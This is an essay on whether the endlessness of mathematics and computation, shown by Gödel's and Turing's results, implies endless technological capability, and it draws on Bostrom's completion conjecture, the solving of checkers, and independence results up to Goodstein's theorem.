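# Whether endless mathematical and computational discovery means endless technological capability

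## The question, the terms and the competing claims

Technological completion is the idea that a civilization that keeps doing research will eventually be able to do every important thing that technology makes possible. Opponents of the idea often appeal to mathematics. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that no fixed set of axioms settles every question of arithmetic and that no single method answers every question about what computer programs will do. Several scientists have inferred that discovery, and therefore invention, has no end. Few people dispute the mathematics, but the step to technology is harder to justify because a civilization can learn a new truth without gaining any new power. The question is whether endless mathematics and endless programs also mean an endless list of capabilities, where a capability is something a civilization can reliably bring about if it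 chooses to.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The answer depends heavily on what counts as technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, defined it as "the sum total of instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information". His examples include language, tractors, machine guns, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual of procedure for meetings. Strictly speaking, a tractor is physical capital, and the technology is the information people need to make tractors. On this definition, a new algorithm or theorem becomes technology as soon as it is useful and people can pass it on, even if nobody builds anything with it. A theorem that helps nobody do anything is knowledge but not technology.

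Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". Obtaining a capability does not mean using it. It also does not mean that life improves, which is why Bostrom prefers "technological development" to "progress".

He points out that the conjecture is not a tautology and gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be consistent with physical law and the available materials, yet depend on a technology so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not reach it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in other areas continues. On the second possibility, he argues that research priorities affect only the timing. A capability that nobody funds will arrive later by some indirect route, or general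 advances will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort suffices. On the first, he argues later in the paper that a long chain of individually feasible steps can only cause delay. A permanent obstacle would have to be a very complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers could neither reach by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts.

In a note, Bostrom compares research effort to sand pouring into a box. The box stands for the space of basic capabilities and has a "large but finite volume", so it eventually fills up wherever one pours. The conjecture's own wording does not include the assumption that the volume is finite. If the list of important basic capabilities were infinite, the civilization might still obtain each one at some date, as the conjecture requires, but there would be no date on which it had them all. Completion in the ordinary sense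 therefore also requires a finite box. The paper comes closest to arguing for this in a passage on cyclical theories of history, where Bostrom remarks that even a system with infinitely many possible states may have only finitely many *perceptibly* different ones. If nobody could notice the difference between two outcomes, it is hard to see why the power to produce one rather than the other should count as an important addition. This suggests that the box is finite but does not prove it.

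The words "important" and "basic" also affect what the conjecture claims. *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, describes it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain "all possible technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". An earlier wording in the page's edit history included Bostrom's phrase "important basic capabilities". Without those adjectives, writing out a million digits of pi is one capability and writing out a million and one digits is another, so the list of capabilities is trivially infinite.

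The adjectives "important" and "basic" may well make the list finite, but they also make it vague. Bostrom gives examples of important new capacities, such as control over ageing and over the brain circuits responsible for well-being, but these don't provide a test of importance. "Basic" presumably separates a general power such as flight from the many aircraft that provide it. A critic can fairly complain that this vagueness protects the conjecture too well, because a defender can call any inconvenient new capability unimportant or a variation on an old one.

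### Three rival claims

Three positions on the question recur in the literature.

- Capabilities can be completed. This is Bostrom's conjecture together with his finite box: if research continues, a civilization eventually holds every important basic capability, and has no more of them to gain.
- Invention never ends. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, asked whether people will eventually have invented everything and answered with "a resounding no", because there will always be more computations to do. The physicists Freeman Dyson and David Deutsch reached similar conclusions, Dyson from Gödel's theorem and Deutsch from the idea that any point in an infinite series lies close to its beginning, as the LessWrong post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* paraphrases him.
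- Discovery never ends, but most of it stops mattering. New theorems and programs keep coming, and after some point they add almost nothing to what anyone can do or would want to do.

Wolfram himself accepts that the last of these is possible. His argument rests on computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running them step by step. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, he likewise says that science will always have more to discover. But he grants in the 2023 essay that people may not care about the computations that remain, and that machines might automate everything people do care about.

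Completion is therefore compatible with endless discovery. A civilization could fill Bostrom's box and go on proving theorems for as long as it lasted. Bostrom and Wolfram disagree only if the endless supply of new mathematics and programs keeps including *important* things, and judging that requires knowing what the supply consists of.

### Proofs and formal systems

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of inference for deriving further statements, called theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* requires that a mechanical procedure be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of statements in which every step passes this check, so checking a proof takes no insight. The usual example of a formal system is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which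 are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. Peano arithmetic is a smaller system that deals only with whole numbers.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. An inconsistent system is trivially complete because it proves every statement, so only consistent systems are of interest.

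Because proofs are finite strings of symbols, a machine can generate every possible string in order of length, check each one, and print the last line of each valid proof. Given unlimited time, it prints every theorem of the system. But if a particular statement has not appeared after a million years, the list gives no way to tell whether it will appear later or never. Much of what follows depends on this difference between listing theorems and deciding whether a given statement is a theorem.

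### Turing machines and the halting problem

Turing's model of a computer, the Turing machine, has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the current state determine, according to a finite table of rules, what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. In the mid-1930s, Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing each proposed a definition of what is computable, and the three turned out to be equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions cover everything a mechanical method can compute.

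Each machine has a finite table of rules, so it can be written down and its description coded as a number. As Avigad (2005) notes in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, a single program can then take the number of any machine, together with an input, and compute whatever that machine would compute. Programs can therefore be inputs to other programs. This fact is used in the halting problem, which is the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

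Suppose some program H always gave the right answer. Then a programmer could use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D runs H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. If the answer is "it stops", D loops forever. If the answer is "it runs forever", D stops at once.

If D stops when given its own text as input, then H must have output "it stops", which makes D loop forever. If D runs forever on that input, then H must have output "it runs forever", which makes D stop. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

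The proof rules out any single method that works out, for every program, whether it stops. People can still work this out for particular programs, and routinely do. A machine can also list all the programs that stop by running every program in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and printing the name of each one when it stops.

The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. Bostrom observes that a closed system with finitely many states must either settle into one state or repeat itself. A computer that returns to an earlier state without having stopped will never stop, so one could run it until it either stops or repeats a state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, roughly 10^2466, and running through them all would take longer than anyone could wait.

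Solving the halting problem is also a first example of a capability that technology will never provide. There are functions that no Turing machine can compute, and Rao (2023), in *Diagonalization and the Incompleteness Theorem*, concludes that if the Church–Turing thesis is true, some ways of manipulating information can never occur in the universe. This is consistent with Bostrom's conjecture, which covers only what some possible technology could provide. But the theory of computation sets limits on technological capability as well as offering an endless field to explore.

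### From halting to Gödel's theorems

Incompleteness follows from the halting problem in a few steps. The first is to express facts about machines as facts about numbers. The article *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* describes how, for every machine M and input w, there is a formula that some whole number satisfies exactly when M accepts w (stops and answers "yes"). The formula uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical symbols, and the number encodes the machine's accepting computation. Any system that covers arithmetic therefore also covers the behaviour of machines.

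Suppose some formal system F of this kind were complete and also *sound*, meaning that all its theorems are true. Scott Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* shows that a program could then use F to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a machine M halts, the program would go through the proofs in F one by one until it found a proof that M halts or a proof that it doesn't. One of these must exist because F is complete, and its conclusion must be true because F is sound. But no program can solve the halting problem, so no such F exists.

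If M halts, any reasonably strong system contains a proof that it does, because the proof need only follow the run step by step. So there must be some machine that runs forever although F contains no proof that it does. Logicians call "M halts" an existence (Σ1) statement, made true by a finite, checkable record of the run. "M never halts" is a universal (Π1) statement about every step of an unending run.

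Gödel's original theorem gets by with less than soundness. In the exact form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, let F be a formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with seven axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. Then one can mechanically construct from F a sentence G such that:

- if F is consistent, there is no proof of G in F;
- if F is 1-consistent, meaning that no false existence statement is a theorem of F, there is no proof of the negation of G in F either.

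Gödel constructed G so that F contains a proof that G is equivalent to "there is no proof of G in F". If F contained a proof of G, it would therefore also contain a proof of G's negation and be inconsistent. G is a universal statement, and it is true if F is consistent. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found another sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved in F, assuming only that F is consistent. The modern form of the first incompleteness theorem is therefore that every consistent formal system that includes this much arithmetic is incomplete.

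The second incompleteness theorem concerns Cons(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of F by stating that no proof in F ends in 0 = 1. If F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic (a little more than Robinson's), there is no proof of Cons(F) in F. Carrying out the first half of Gödel's argument inside F gives a proof in F that Cons(F) implies the Gödel sentence G. A proof of Cons(F) in F would therefore give a proof of G in F, which does not exist if F is consistent.

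Unprovability is always relative to a system, so these theorems don't show that some truths are unprovable in every system, though people often read them that way. G has a one-line proof in the system that adds G as an axiom. Whether anyone should believe the new axiom is a separate question, and it is a serious one for statements independent of ZFC, since no proof by today's ordinary methods could settle them.

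Gödel's incompleteness theorems also do not apply to some substantial theories. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete, and that a mechanical procedure decides every statement in it. The same holds for elementary Euclidean geometry. These theories are narrower than they sound, because one cannot define the whole numbers within them. But much engineering deals with lengths, angles and other continuous quantities, so it would be a mistake to assume that all mathematics useful to technology is endless in Gödel's way.

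### Endless axioms, endless theorems, endless programs

People who call mathematics inexhaustible may mean any of three things, and an argument that establishes one does not necessarily establish the others.

They may mean, as Dyson did, that mathematicians will always need new axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls systems that contain Robinson arithmetic "essentially incomplete", because adding axioms cannot make them complete. Adding the unprovable sentence G to such a system, F, produces another formal system that contains arithmetic, so it has an unprovable sentence of its own. The same is true of every further addition, as long as the axioms remain consistent and mechanically checkable.

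People who say mathematical discovery is endless may mean only that a single, fixed set of axioms has infinitely many theorems. This is true but trivial, since 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on already form an infinite list. Euclidean geometry also has infinitely many theorems, yet a mechanical procedure can decide whether any statement in it is a theorem, so having infinitely many theorems does not depend on Gödel's results. In systems with enough arithmetic, undecidability means that no such procedure exists. Even mathematicians who never change their axioms will therefore not reduce their subject to a routine that always delivers an answer.

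Or they may mean that there are endlessly many programs. A machine can list them all. The programs one would most like to list are those that finish on every input, but no program can list exactly the functions they compute. Avigad explains why. Suppose there were such a list, k0, k1, k2 and so on, in a form that lets one compute any entry on any input. Define a new function d by the rule d(x) = kx(x) + 1, so that d(5) is one more than the result of k5 on the input 5. A program can compute d and will finish on every input. But d differs from k0 on the input 0, from k1 on the input 1, and from every other function on the list in the same way, so the list leaves out a function that an always-finishing program can compute.

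This last result comes closest to what people imagine when they speak of endless invention, since a program does something. But all we know about d is that it differs from each function in the catalogue on at least one input, and its construction gives no one a reason to want it.

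## Why progress on a fixed goal runs out while the list of goals can grow

Much of what people want from technology has a limit. A medicine can cure at most every patient who takes it, and a solar panel cannot turn more light into electricity than falls on it. New knowledge can only bring a civilization closer to such a limit, so even an endless supply of theorems and programs can produce only limited progress on any one such goal.

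### The ceiling on a fixed goal

A fixed goal is a task with a stated measure of success that does not change as knowledge grows. Suppose we score performance on it from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success, and nobody ever forgets the best method found so far. A discovery can then raise the record, meaning the best score so far, or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it, because people can ignore a worse method. Since the record never falls and can't exceed 1, it must converge. To see why, let L be the lowest number that the record never exceeds. The record eventually comes within any given distance of L, however small, since otherwise a lower number would also be a ceiling. It then stays that close because it never falls.

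The gains from all discoveries toward a fixed goal add up to at most 1. So at most 100 discoveries can each add 0.01 or more, and at most 1,000 can each add 0.001 or more. Even if discovery never stops, further discoveries eventually add almost nothing to that goal, a state called saturation.

This argument doesn't establish the value of L, which could be far above today's record or well short of 1. Theory gives that value for a few goals, such as protecting data from noise, where the best error-correcting codes already come close to it, but for most goals nobody knows it. Civilizations also lose techniques, and a goal stops being fixed when the world changes in response to our efforts, as when insects evolve resistance to a pesticide.

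Convergence can also be extremely slow. Suppose that after *n* discoveries the gap between the record and perfection is 1 divided by the number of digits in *n*. After a million discoveries the gap is still 1/7, and closing it to 0.01 takes about 10^99 discoveries. Long, slow improvement also occurs in practice, as in a laboratory experiment where bacteria have kept getting fitter for tens of thousands of generations by smaller and smaller steps.

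There is also no general way to calculate when the large gains are over. Suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on and run in parallel, and a score rises by 1/2^k whenever program *k* stops. The score never falls, and it cannot pass 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. If a program could compute, for every *k*, a time after which less than 1/2^k remained to be gained, then any program *k* still running at that time would never stop. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no program can compute how fast the score converges. Real technologies are not built like this, but the example shows that we can know a record must level off without being able to calculate when.

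Whether progress looks limited also depends on the scale used to measure it. Raising the success rate of an operation from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009, but it cuts the number of failures to a tenth. The number of operations per failure rises from 100 to 1,000, and this measure has no upper limit. For patients, the bounded scale is the right one, because the improvement saves nine people in every thousand and all later improvements together can save only one more.

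A tiny gain on one goal can still be decisive for another. If a process has a million steps and fails when any step fails, then at a success rate of 0.99999 per step the whole process works about once in 22,000 attempts. Raising that rate to 0.9999999, a gain of less than 0.00001, makes the process work nine times in ten. Saturation on one goal therefore doesn't mean that further work on it is worthless.

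### A bounded device has a finite list of behaviours

Counting gives a more concrete limit. A device that takes *n* bits of input (each a 0 or a 1) and returns one bit can compute only 2^(2^n) different functions, because it must return 0 or 1 for each of the 2^n possible inputs. An example is an alarm that reads several on-off sensors and either rings or stays silent. With two input bits, there are four possible inputs and 16 functions. With eight, there are 256 inputs and 2^256 functions, about 10^77.

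There are exactly 16 functions that take two bits and return one, and no theorem can add another. Mathematics can help us choose the one that suits a purpose or build it with fewer parts, but two devices that give the same answer to every input do the same thing, however different they are inside. A device with a fixed amount of memory also has a finite number of possible rule tables. If it has *s* internal states and reads and returns one bit at each step, the number is (2s)^(2s), or about 2 × 10^19 for eight states.

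The list of functions is finite but too long to go through. A machine that had tested 10^18 functions every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of the 10^77 functions of eight bits, so people could keep finding new and better ones for as long as they looked. Each extra input bit squares the number of functions. A civilization that could keep building larger devices would never reach the end of the list, but its new behaviours would depend on a growing supply of matter and energy as well as on new mathematics.

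For a fixed goal and a bounded device, some option is best. Once somebody has found it, no later discovery can improve on it.

### Checkers, a finished goal

People have reached this point with checkers (draughts in Britain). Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (*Checkers is solved*, 2007) showed by computer that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both the start and the end of the game.

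The researchers worked backwards from checkers positions with one piece on the board, which its owner has already won. Every two-piece position leads either to one of these or to a repetition, which counts as a draw, so computers could work out its result too. The researchers continued up to ten pieces and built a table of 39 trillion positions with the correct result for each. Players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear fast and games soon reach positions in the table.

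A managing program worked forwards from the start of the game, building a tree of moves and replies and sending unsettled positions to other computers, which first tried Chinook, the team's checkers-playing program, and then a search method designed for proving results. A proof that a player can avoid losing needs only one adequate move at each of that player's turns, but it must cover every reply by the opponent. Because of this kind of pruning, only 19 of roughly 300 three-move openings needed solving. The forward search covered around 10^14 positions, or about one in five million of the game's possible positions.

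The work began in 1989 and stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard. When the team restarted in 2001, faster computers took a month to rebuild the tables for up to eight pieces, which had originally taken seven years. Schaeffer told the reporter Kenneth Chang that the result is a computational proof, not a formal mathematical one. The team checked the computations for consistency, had some of them independently verified, and argued that a single error deep in the tree would be very unlikely to change the result.

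Checkers is "weakly solved", meaning that a program has a strategy from the starting position that never loses. Strongly solving it would mean knowing the correct result of every position, and Schaeffer and colleagues considered storing all those results impractical. The stored proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after an opponent blunders. So the goal of never losing has been fully met and no theorem can improve on it, but the goal of punishing every mistake is still unmet.

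The last stage of solving checkers barely improved anyone's ability to win games. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost three games between 1950 and 1991, and by 1996 the program Chinook was already much stronger than any human. Grandmasters had believed for decades that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the computations after 2001 mainly proved them right.

Chess has a finite number of positions, somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50, so there is a limit to how well it can be played, though nobody has solved it. But people can always make a new game by playing checkers on a larger board, and each new game is another fixed goal with its own limit.

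### Goals without a ceiling

The convergence argument doesn't apply to some goals, because their measure of success has no upper limit or shifts as others improve. Pursuing these goals may or may not lead to new capabilities.

Beating a rival is the most familiar of them. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gave the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first needs one of 220 metres. The race can absorb unlimited money, but a 220-metre yacht is the same capability at a larger size. Rivalry adds something new only when it forces a competitor to find a different method, and different methods may run out. They did in checkers, where two perfect players always draw.

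In his review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspects that sport could end in a similar way. He argues that if scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift, and the contest would come down to who followed the perfect regimen most faithfully.

Other goals concern quantities that could always be larger, such as wealth, population or length of life. Increasing them does not add a new basic capability, and physics limits how large they can get. *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* (Business Insider) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that another million years of the last century's growth rates would multiply the economy by 10^3000, which he thinks is physically impossible. Growth of only 0.7 percent a year would produce that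 factor. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) thought that current rates could not last even ten thousand years. At 2 percent a year, output would grow over that period by a factor of about 10^86, and the galaxy has only about 10^69 atoms.

The desire for novelty is harder to dismiss, because a person who wants something new each day isn't trying to improve a score that could level off. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this against his colleague Hanson on Econlib (2010). Hanson had told him that people will discover all useful science and technology within a million years, because there is only so much to know. Caplan asked whether the same would be true of art. He suggested that "useful" may be more like "interesting" than like "true", in which case people could create novel applications forever even if science stopped advancing.

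A reviewer of *Deep Utopia* on steve.blog (2024) similarly argues that the number of possible ideas has no upper bound because each idea recombines earlier ones. The number of combinations does grow fast, mostly because of groups larger than pairs. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs but about 10^30 possible groups of any size.

Most combinations are useless, however, and finding the useful ones takes testing. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains a model by the economist Martin Weitzman in which the cost of testing combinations, rather than the supply of ideas, eventually limits progress. If combining and testing two ideas costs $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could test 21 million pairs a year, and about 6,500 ideas are enough to provide that many pairs. An unlimited stock of untested combinations therefore does not guarantee even a steady flow of new capabilities.

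People also pursue mathematics for its own sake, and for them a new theorem is the goal. The supply of theorems is endless in the ways that Gödel's and Turing's results describe. But listing the proof of each theorem as a separate capability is like counting each further digit of pi as one. The supply of theorems that people could enjoy may also be smaller. The informal essay *With a Whimper* borrows from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin the idea that elegant results eventually run out, because there are more short truths than short proofs. A count supports part of this idea. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only about 10^2000 texts of up to 1,000 symbols, so the number of proofs that fit on a page is finite. But no civilization could read more than a minute fraction of them, so short proofs will not run out in practice.

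Finally, people can make goals up. In the podcast interview, Bostrom described golf as an arbitrary goal with built-in restrictions, since the player could otherwise pick up the ball and drop it in each hole. There is no limit to the number of games like this. But someone who can already put a ball in a hole gains no new power over the world by agreeing to do it with a club. The list of games can therefore grow forever without adding to technology.

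### Counting goals and weighing them

The claims that capability saturates and that it is endless can therefore both be true. Performance on each goal levels off, but the number of goals a civilization has mastered can keep rising because new goals keep joining the list.

Whether a growing list of goals means endless progress depends on how much the new goals are worth. One way to measure total progress is to score each goal from 0 to 1, multiply each score by a weight for the goal's importance, and add up the results. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in the order a civilization takes up the goals, the total can never exceed 1. Since the total also never falls, it levels off just as the score on a single goal does, even though the list of mastered goals grows forever. If every new goal has the same weight as the last, the total has no upper limit.

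There is also a case in between, where the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The importance of each new goal shrinks towards zero, yet the total still grows without limit, because each doubling of the number of goals adds about 0.7. The growth is slow, and the first million goals have a total weight of about 14. So a defender of completion has to show that the importance of new inventions is falling fast enough to keep the total finite.

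We can't tell from history which case applies. Jason Crawford argues in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that some areas of innovation may slow down, but people will keep discovering new ones. We would expect to see a few centuries of that pattern early on in any of the three cases. Bostrom's use of "important" and "basic" in his completion conjecture gives almost all later goals a weight of zero. Wolfram expects endless invention, which requires the weights to stay large, and he concedes that they may not.

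### Whether interesting things run out

Bostrom came closest to discussing these weights in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks how people could live well at "technological maturity", when almost everything worth inventing already exists. One value he examines is interestingness. In passages quoted on steve.blog, he predicts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the arrival of superintelligent machines. It might stay very high for a decade or so and then fall far below its level in even fairly stagnant periods of history, because people may by then have made the most important discoveries. He also expects that in a very long life, each further year would quite soon be less interesting than the last.

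Elsewhere in the book he describes the same future more warmly. Life could be like a kaleidoscope, in which a fixed set of rules keeps producing different patterns, with sameness at one level and "inexhaustible richness and novelty at other levels". This agrees with the forecast of decline, because new patterns can keep appearing when there are no new rules to find. A kaleidoscope with finitely many distinguishable patterns must eventually repeat itself, by the argument about finite systems in Bostrom's earlier paper. But a viewer who saw a new pattern every second for a billion years would see only about 3 × 10^16 of them, and a simple kaleidoscope can have far more patterns than that.

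According to Alexander's review, Bostrom is unsure whether a billion-year life would exhaust the space of possible art. He suggests that people could adjust their criteria and learn to appreciate finer differences. He also notes that some pleasures don't depend on novelty, since a cup of tea may be as good at 200 as at 100. People who do care about discovery could spread it out. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he said that "ignorance might become a scarce commodity" and imagined saving some mysteries for special occasions. Rationing makes sense only if the supply of good questions is limited.

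The reviewer on steve.blog calls the forecast of declining interestingness "patently false", and argues that processes such as evolution and culture are computationally irreducible, so people will never finish exploring what they produce. This argument supports an endless supply of new patterns, which Bostrom already allows for with his kaleidoscope, but it does not show that the patterns will matter as much as, say, the discovery of electricity did. The pseudonymous reviewer Bayesian Investor, writing on *Deep Utopia* (2024), said this part of the book convinced him that he was confused about which kind of interestingness he valued. The philosopher Hammerton's (2024) review found that the book hedges on several key questions.

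A stronger objection is that the judges may change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in the essay *Complex Novelty* that the problems worth a mind's effort are those it finds neither trivial nor impossible. Humans have more such problems than chimpanzees do, and he thinks the number grows faster than brain size. On this view, a civilization of growing minds would keep finding new goals that matter to it, including some that people today could not understand. Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, was more interested in what vastly more capable creatures would do than in how someone like himself would fill the time, and he doubted that their values would resemble Bostrom's.

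If minds cannot grow without limit, Yudkowsky's argument gives a longer list of worthwhile problems but not an endless one, because a brain or computer of fixed size has finitely many states and can distinguish only finitely many problems. Hanson's point doesn't depend on growth, since creatures of a fixed size could still change what they care about, and each change would reassign the weights. The weighted total could then fall as well as rise, so the convergence argument would no longer apply to the total, though it would still apply to every goal whose measure of success stayed the same.

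## Unprovable statements and whether any of them matter in practice

Meeting a growing list of goals requires new knowledge, and Freeman Dyson thought Gödel's theorem guaranteed an endless supply of it. There are infinitely many unprovable statements, but it is much less clear that anyone will ever need one to build or do something.

### Dyson's argument and Feferman's reply

In a 2004 review of a book by the physicist Brian Greene, Dyson argued that both pure mathematics and physics are inexhaustible. *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (Silver, 2004), a post to a mailing list of logicians, quotes the main passage. Whatever finite set of rules mathematicians adopt, Dyson wrote, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved by those rules. He argued that the laws of physics are also a finite set of rules and include the rules of mathematics, so Gödel's theorem applies to them too, and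 even about the basic equations "our knowledge will always be incomplete".

The logician Solomon Feferman answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He granted that if physicists wrote their laws as a consistent formal system containing arithmetic, that system would have undecidable statements. But the undecidable statements that Gödel's theorem supplies are about whole numbers, so the physical part of the system could still be complete. The logician Torkel Franzén made the same point by imagining a complete theory of "stars, ghosts and cats", which Gödel's theorem allows as long as nobody can read its statements as being about whole numbers.

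Feferman also looked at the mathematics physicists use. All of it fits inside ZFC, and he saw no evidence that anyone applying mathematics would ever need more. In a lecture two years later, *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (Feferman 2006), he repeated a stronger conjecture, that all the mathematics science can apply fits in a conservative extension of Peano arithmetic. Such a system has a richer vocabulary, but it proves no arithmetical statement that Peano arithmetic can't already prove. If he is right, the mathematics behind bridges and reactors needs only axioms far weaker than the ones mathematicians already accept.

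Feferman still didn't think science would end. Any set of axioms has infinitely many consequences, and people have derived only finitely many of them at any moment. In his experience, progress depends much more on ingenuity with accepted principles than on new ones. Dyson accepted the correction in print and thanked Feferman for showing that the case for endless science doesn't need Gödel.

So the two men still agreed that science is endless, but their reason gives little support to endless invention, because most of the theorems that follow from any set of axioms are useless. A weak point in Feferman's separation of physics from arithmetic is that a physical system can carry out a computation, and a question about what it will eventually do is then a question about whole numbers.

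### Showing that a thing works and showing that it never fails

Whether unprovability matters in practice depends largely on the kind of statement we need to prove. A true existence statement always has a proof if a computation can check an example. The statement that a program stops is of this kind, and so is "this circuit adds these two numbers correctly". If a device does a job, a record of it doing the job proves that it can, without any new axiom.

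The same goes for devices that nobody has invented yet. If some finite design meets a specification that a computer can check, a program that tries all designs, smallest first, will eventually find it. In practice, the main obstacle is that the search may take longer than the universe will last. Incompleteness adds another obstacle, because if no suitable design exists, there may be no proof of that, and a civilization could keep searching without ever learning that it should stop.

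"No such design exists" and "this device never fails" are both universal statements. Some true universal statements have no proof in a given system. Gödel's sentence is one, and Gregory Chaitin found infinitely many more about the lengths of computer programs. We can turn any universal statement into a machine that checks the cases one by one and stops if it finds an exception. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, described two such machines from 2016. One, with 4,888 states, stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. The other, with 5,372 states, stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, is false. A thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) reduced the Goldbach machine to 26 states, and BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026) lists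 a September preprint with a 120-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis.

Universal statements have a reassuring property. If one of them is independent of ZFC, it is true. A false one would have an exception, the exception would be a finite thing that anyone could check, and the check would be a disproof in ZFC. So if Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC, no even number that anyone ever meets will break it. An engineer who relied on the conjecture would never come to grief, and would lack only the proof. (Showing that it is independent would take stronger assumptions than ZFC, since by this argument it would also show that the conjecture is true.)

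Other statements mix the two kinds. "This program finishes on every input" means that for every input there is a finite run that ends. Independence doesn't make such a statement true. "Some program gives the right answer on every input" mixes the two kinds in the opposite order. A civilization could use such a program every day without being able to prove that it is always right.

All of this concerns devices that run without limit. A processor that takes a billion steps a second takes about 3 × 10^18 steps in a century. Running a copy from the same starting state with the same inputs would show whether it crashes within that century, and the number of possible inputs is finite. Every claim about a finite device over a bounded time is therefore decidable in principle, at least for the mathematical model of the device. Only testing can show whether the physical device matches the model.

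### The continuum hypothesis

The best-known statement independent of ZFC is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and the hypothesis is that no set has a size in between. Gödel showed in 1938 that nobody can refute it in ZFC, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that nobody can prove it in ZFC either. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

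No arithmetical fact depends on whether the continuum hypothesis is true. Inside any universe of sets that obeys the usual axioms, Gödel found a smaller universe, the constructible sets, where the hypothesis holds. Both universes have the same whole numbers, so a statement about whole numbers is true in both or false in both. If a mathematician proves an arithmetical statement using the continuum hypothesis, the statement is true in the constructible universe and therefore in the original one. This works for every universe that obeys the axioms, so the statement must have a proof without the hypothesis. A similar argument covers proofs that assume the hypothesis is false, because Cohen enlarged a universe until the hypothesis failed without adding any whole numbers.

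Joseph Shoenfield extended this in 1961 to many statements about infinite sequences of whole numbers, a result usually known as Shoenfield absoluteness. The axiom of choice, the C in ZFC, is just as irrelevant to arithmetic. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by people who study small Turing machines, uses Shoenfield's theorem to conclude that the axiom doesn't change which machines' behaviour can be proved.

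Whether a program stops is a fact about whole numbers, so the truth or falsity of the continuum hypothesis makes no difference to how any computer behaves, or to anything a computer could simulate step by step. New axioms could give us new power only if they had consequences for arithmetic.

### Finite statements that need stronger axioms

Goodstein's theorem is the clearest small example of such an axiom. Take a number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1, then change every 3 into a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the first step gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the next gives 4 − 1 = 3. The number is now smaller than the base, so changing the base no longer affects it, and subtracting 1 at each step takes it to 2, 1 and 0.

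If the sequence starts at 4, which is 2^2, the first step gives 3^3 − 1 = 26, and the next values are 41, 60 and 83. The values keep climbing for a very long time. They eventually return to 0, but the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. His proof replaces the changing base with an infinite number, so that changing the base has no effect and subtracting 1 always makes the result smaller. Such infinite numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever, so the sequence must reach 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the theorem cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic. It can be proved in ZFC. Peano arithmetic can still prove that the sequence reaches 0 from any particular starting number, because that is an existence statement, but it has no single proof that covers every starting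 number.

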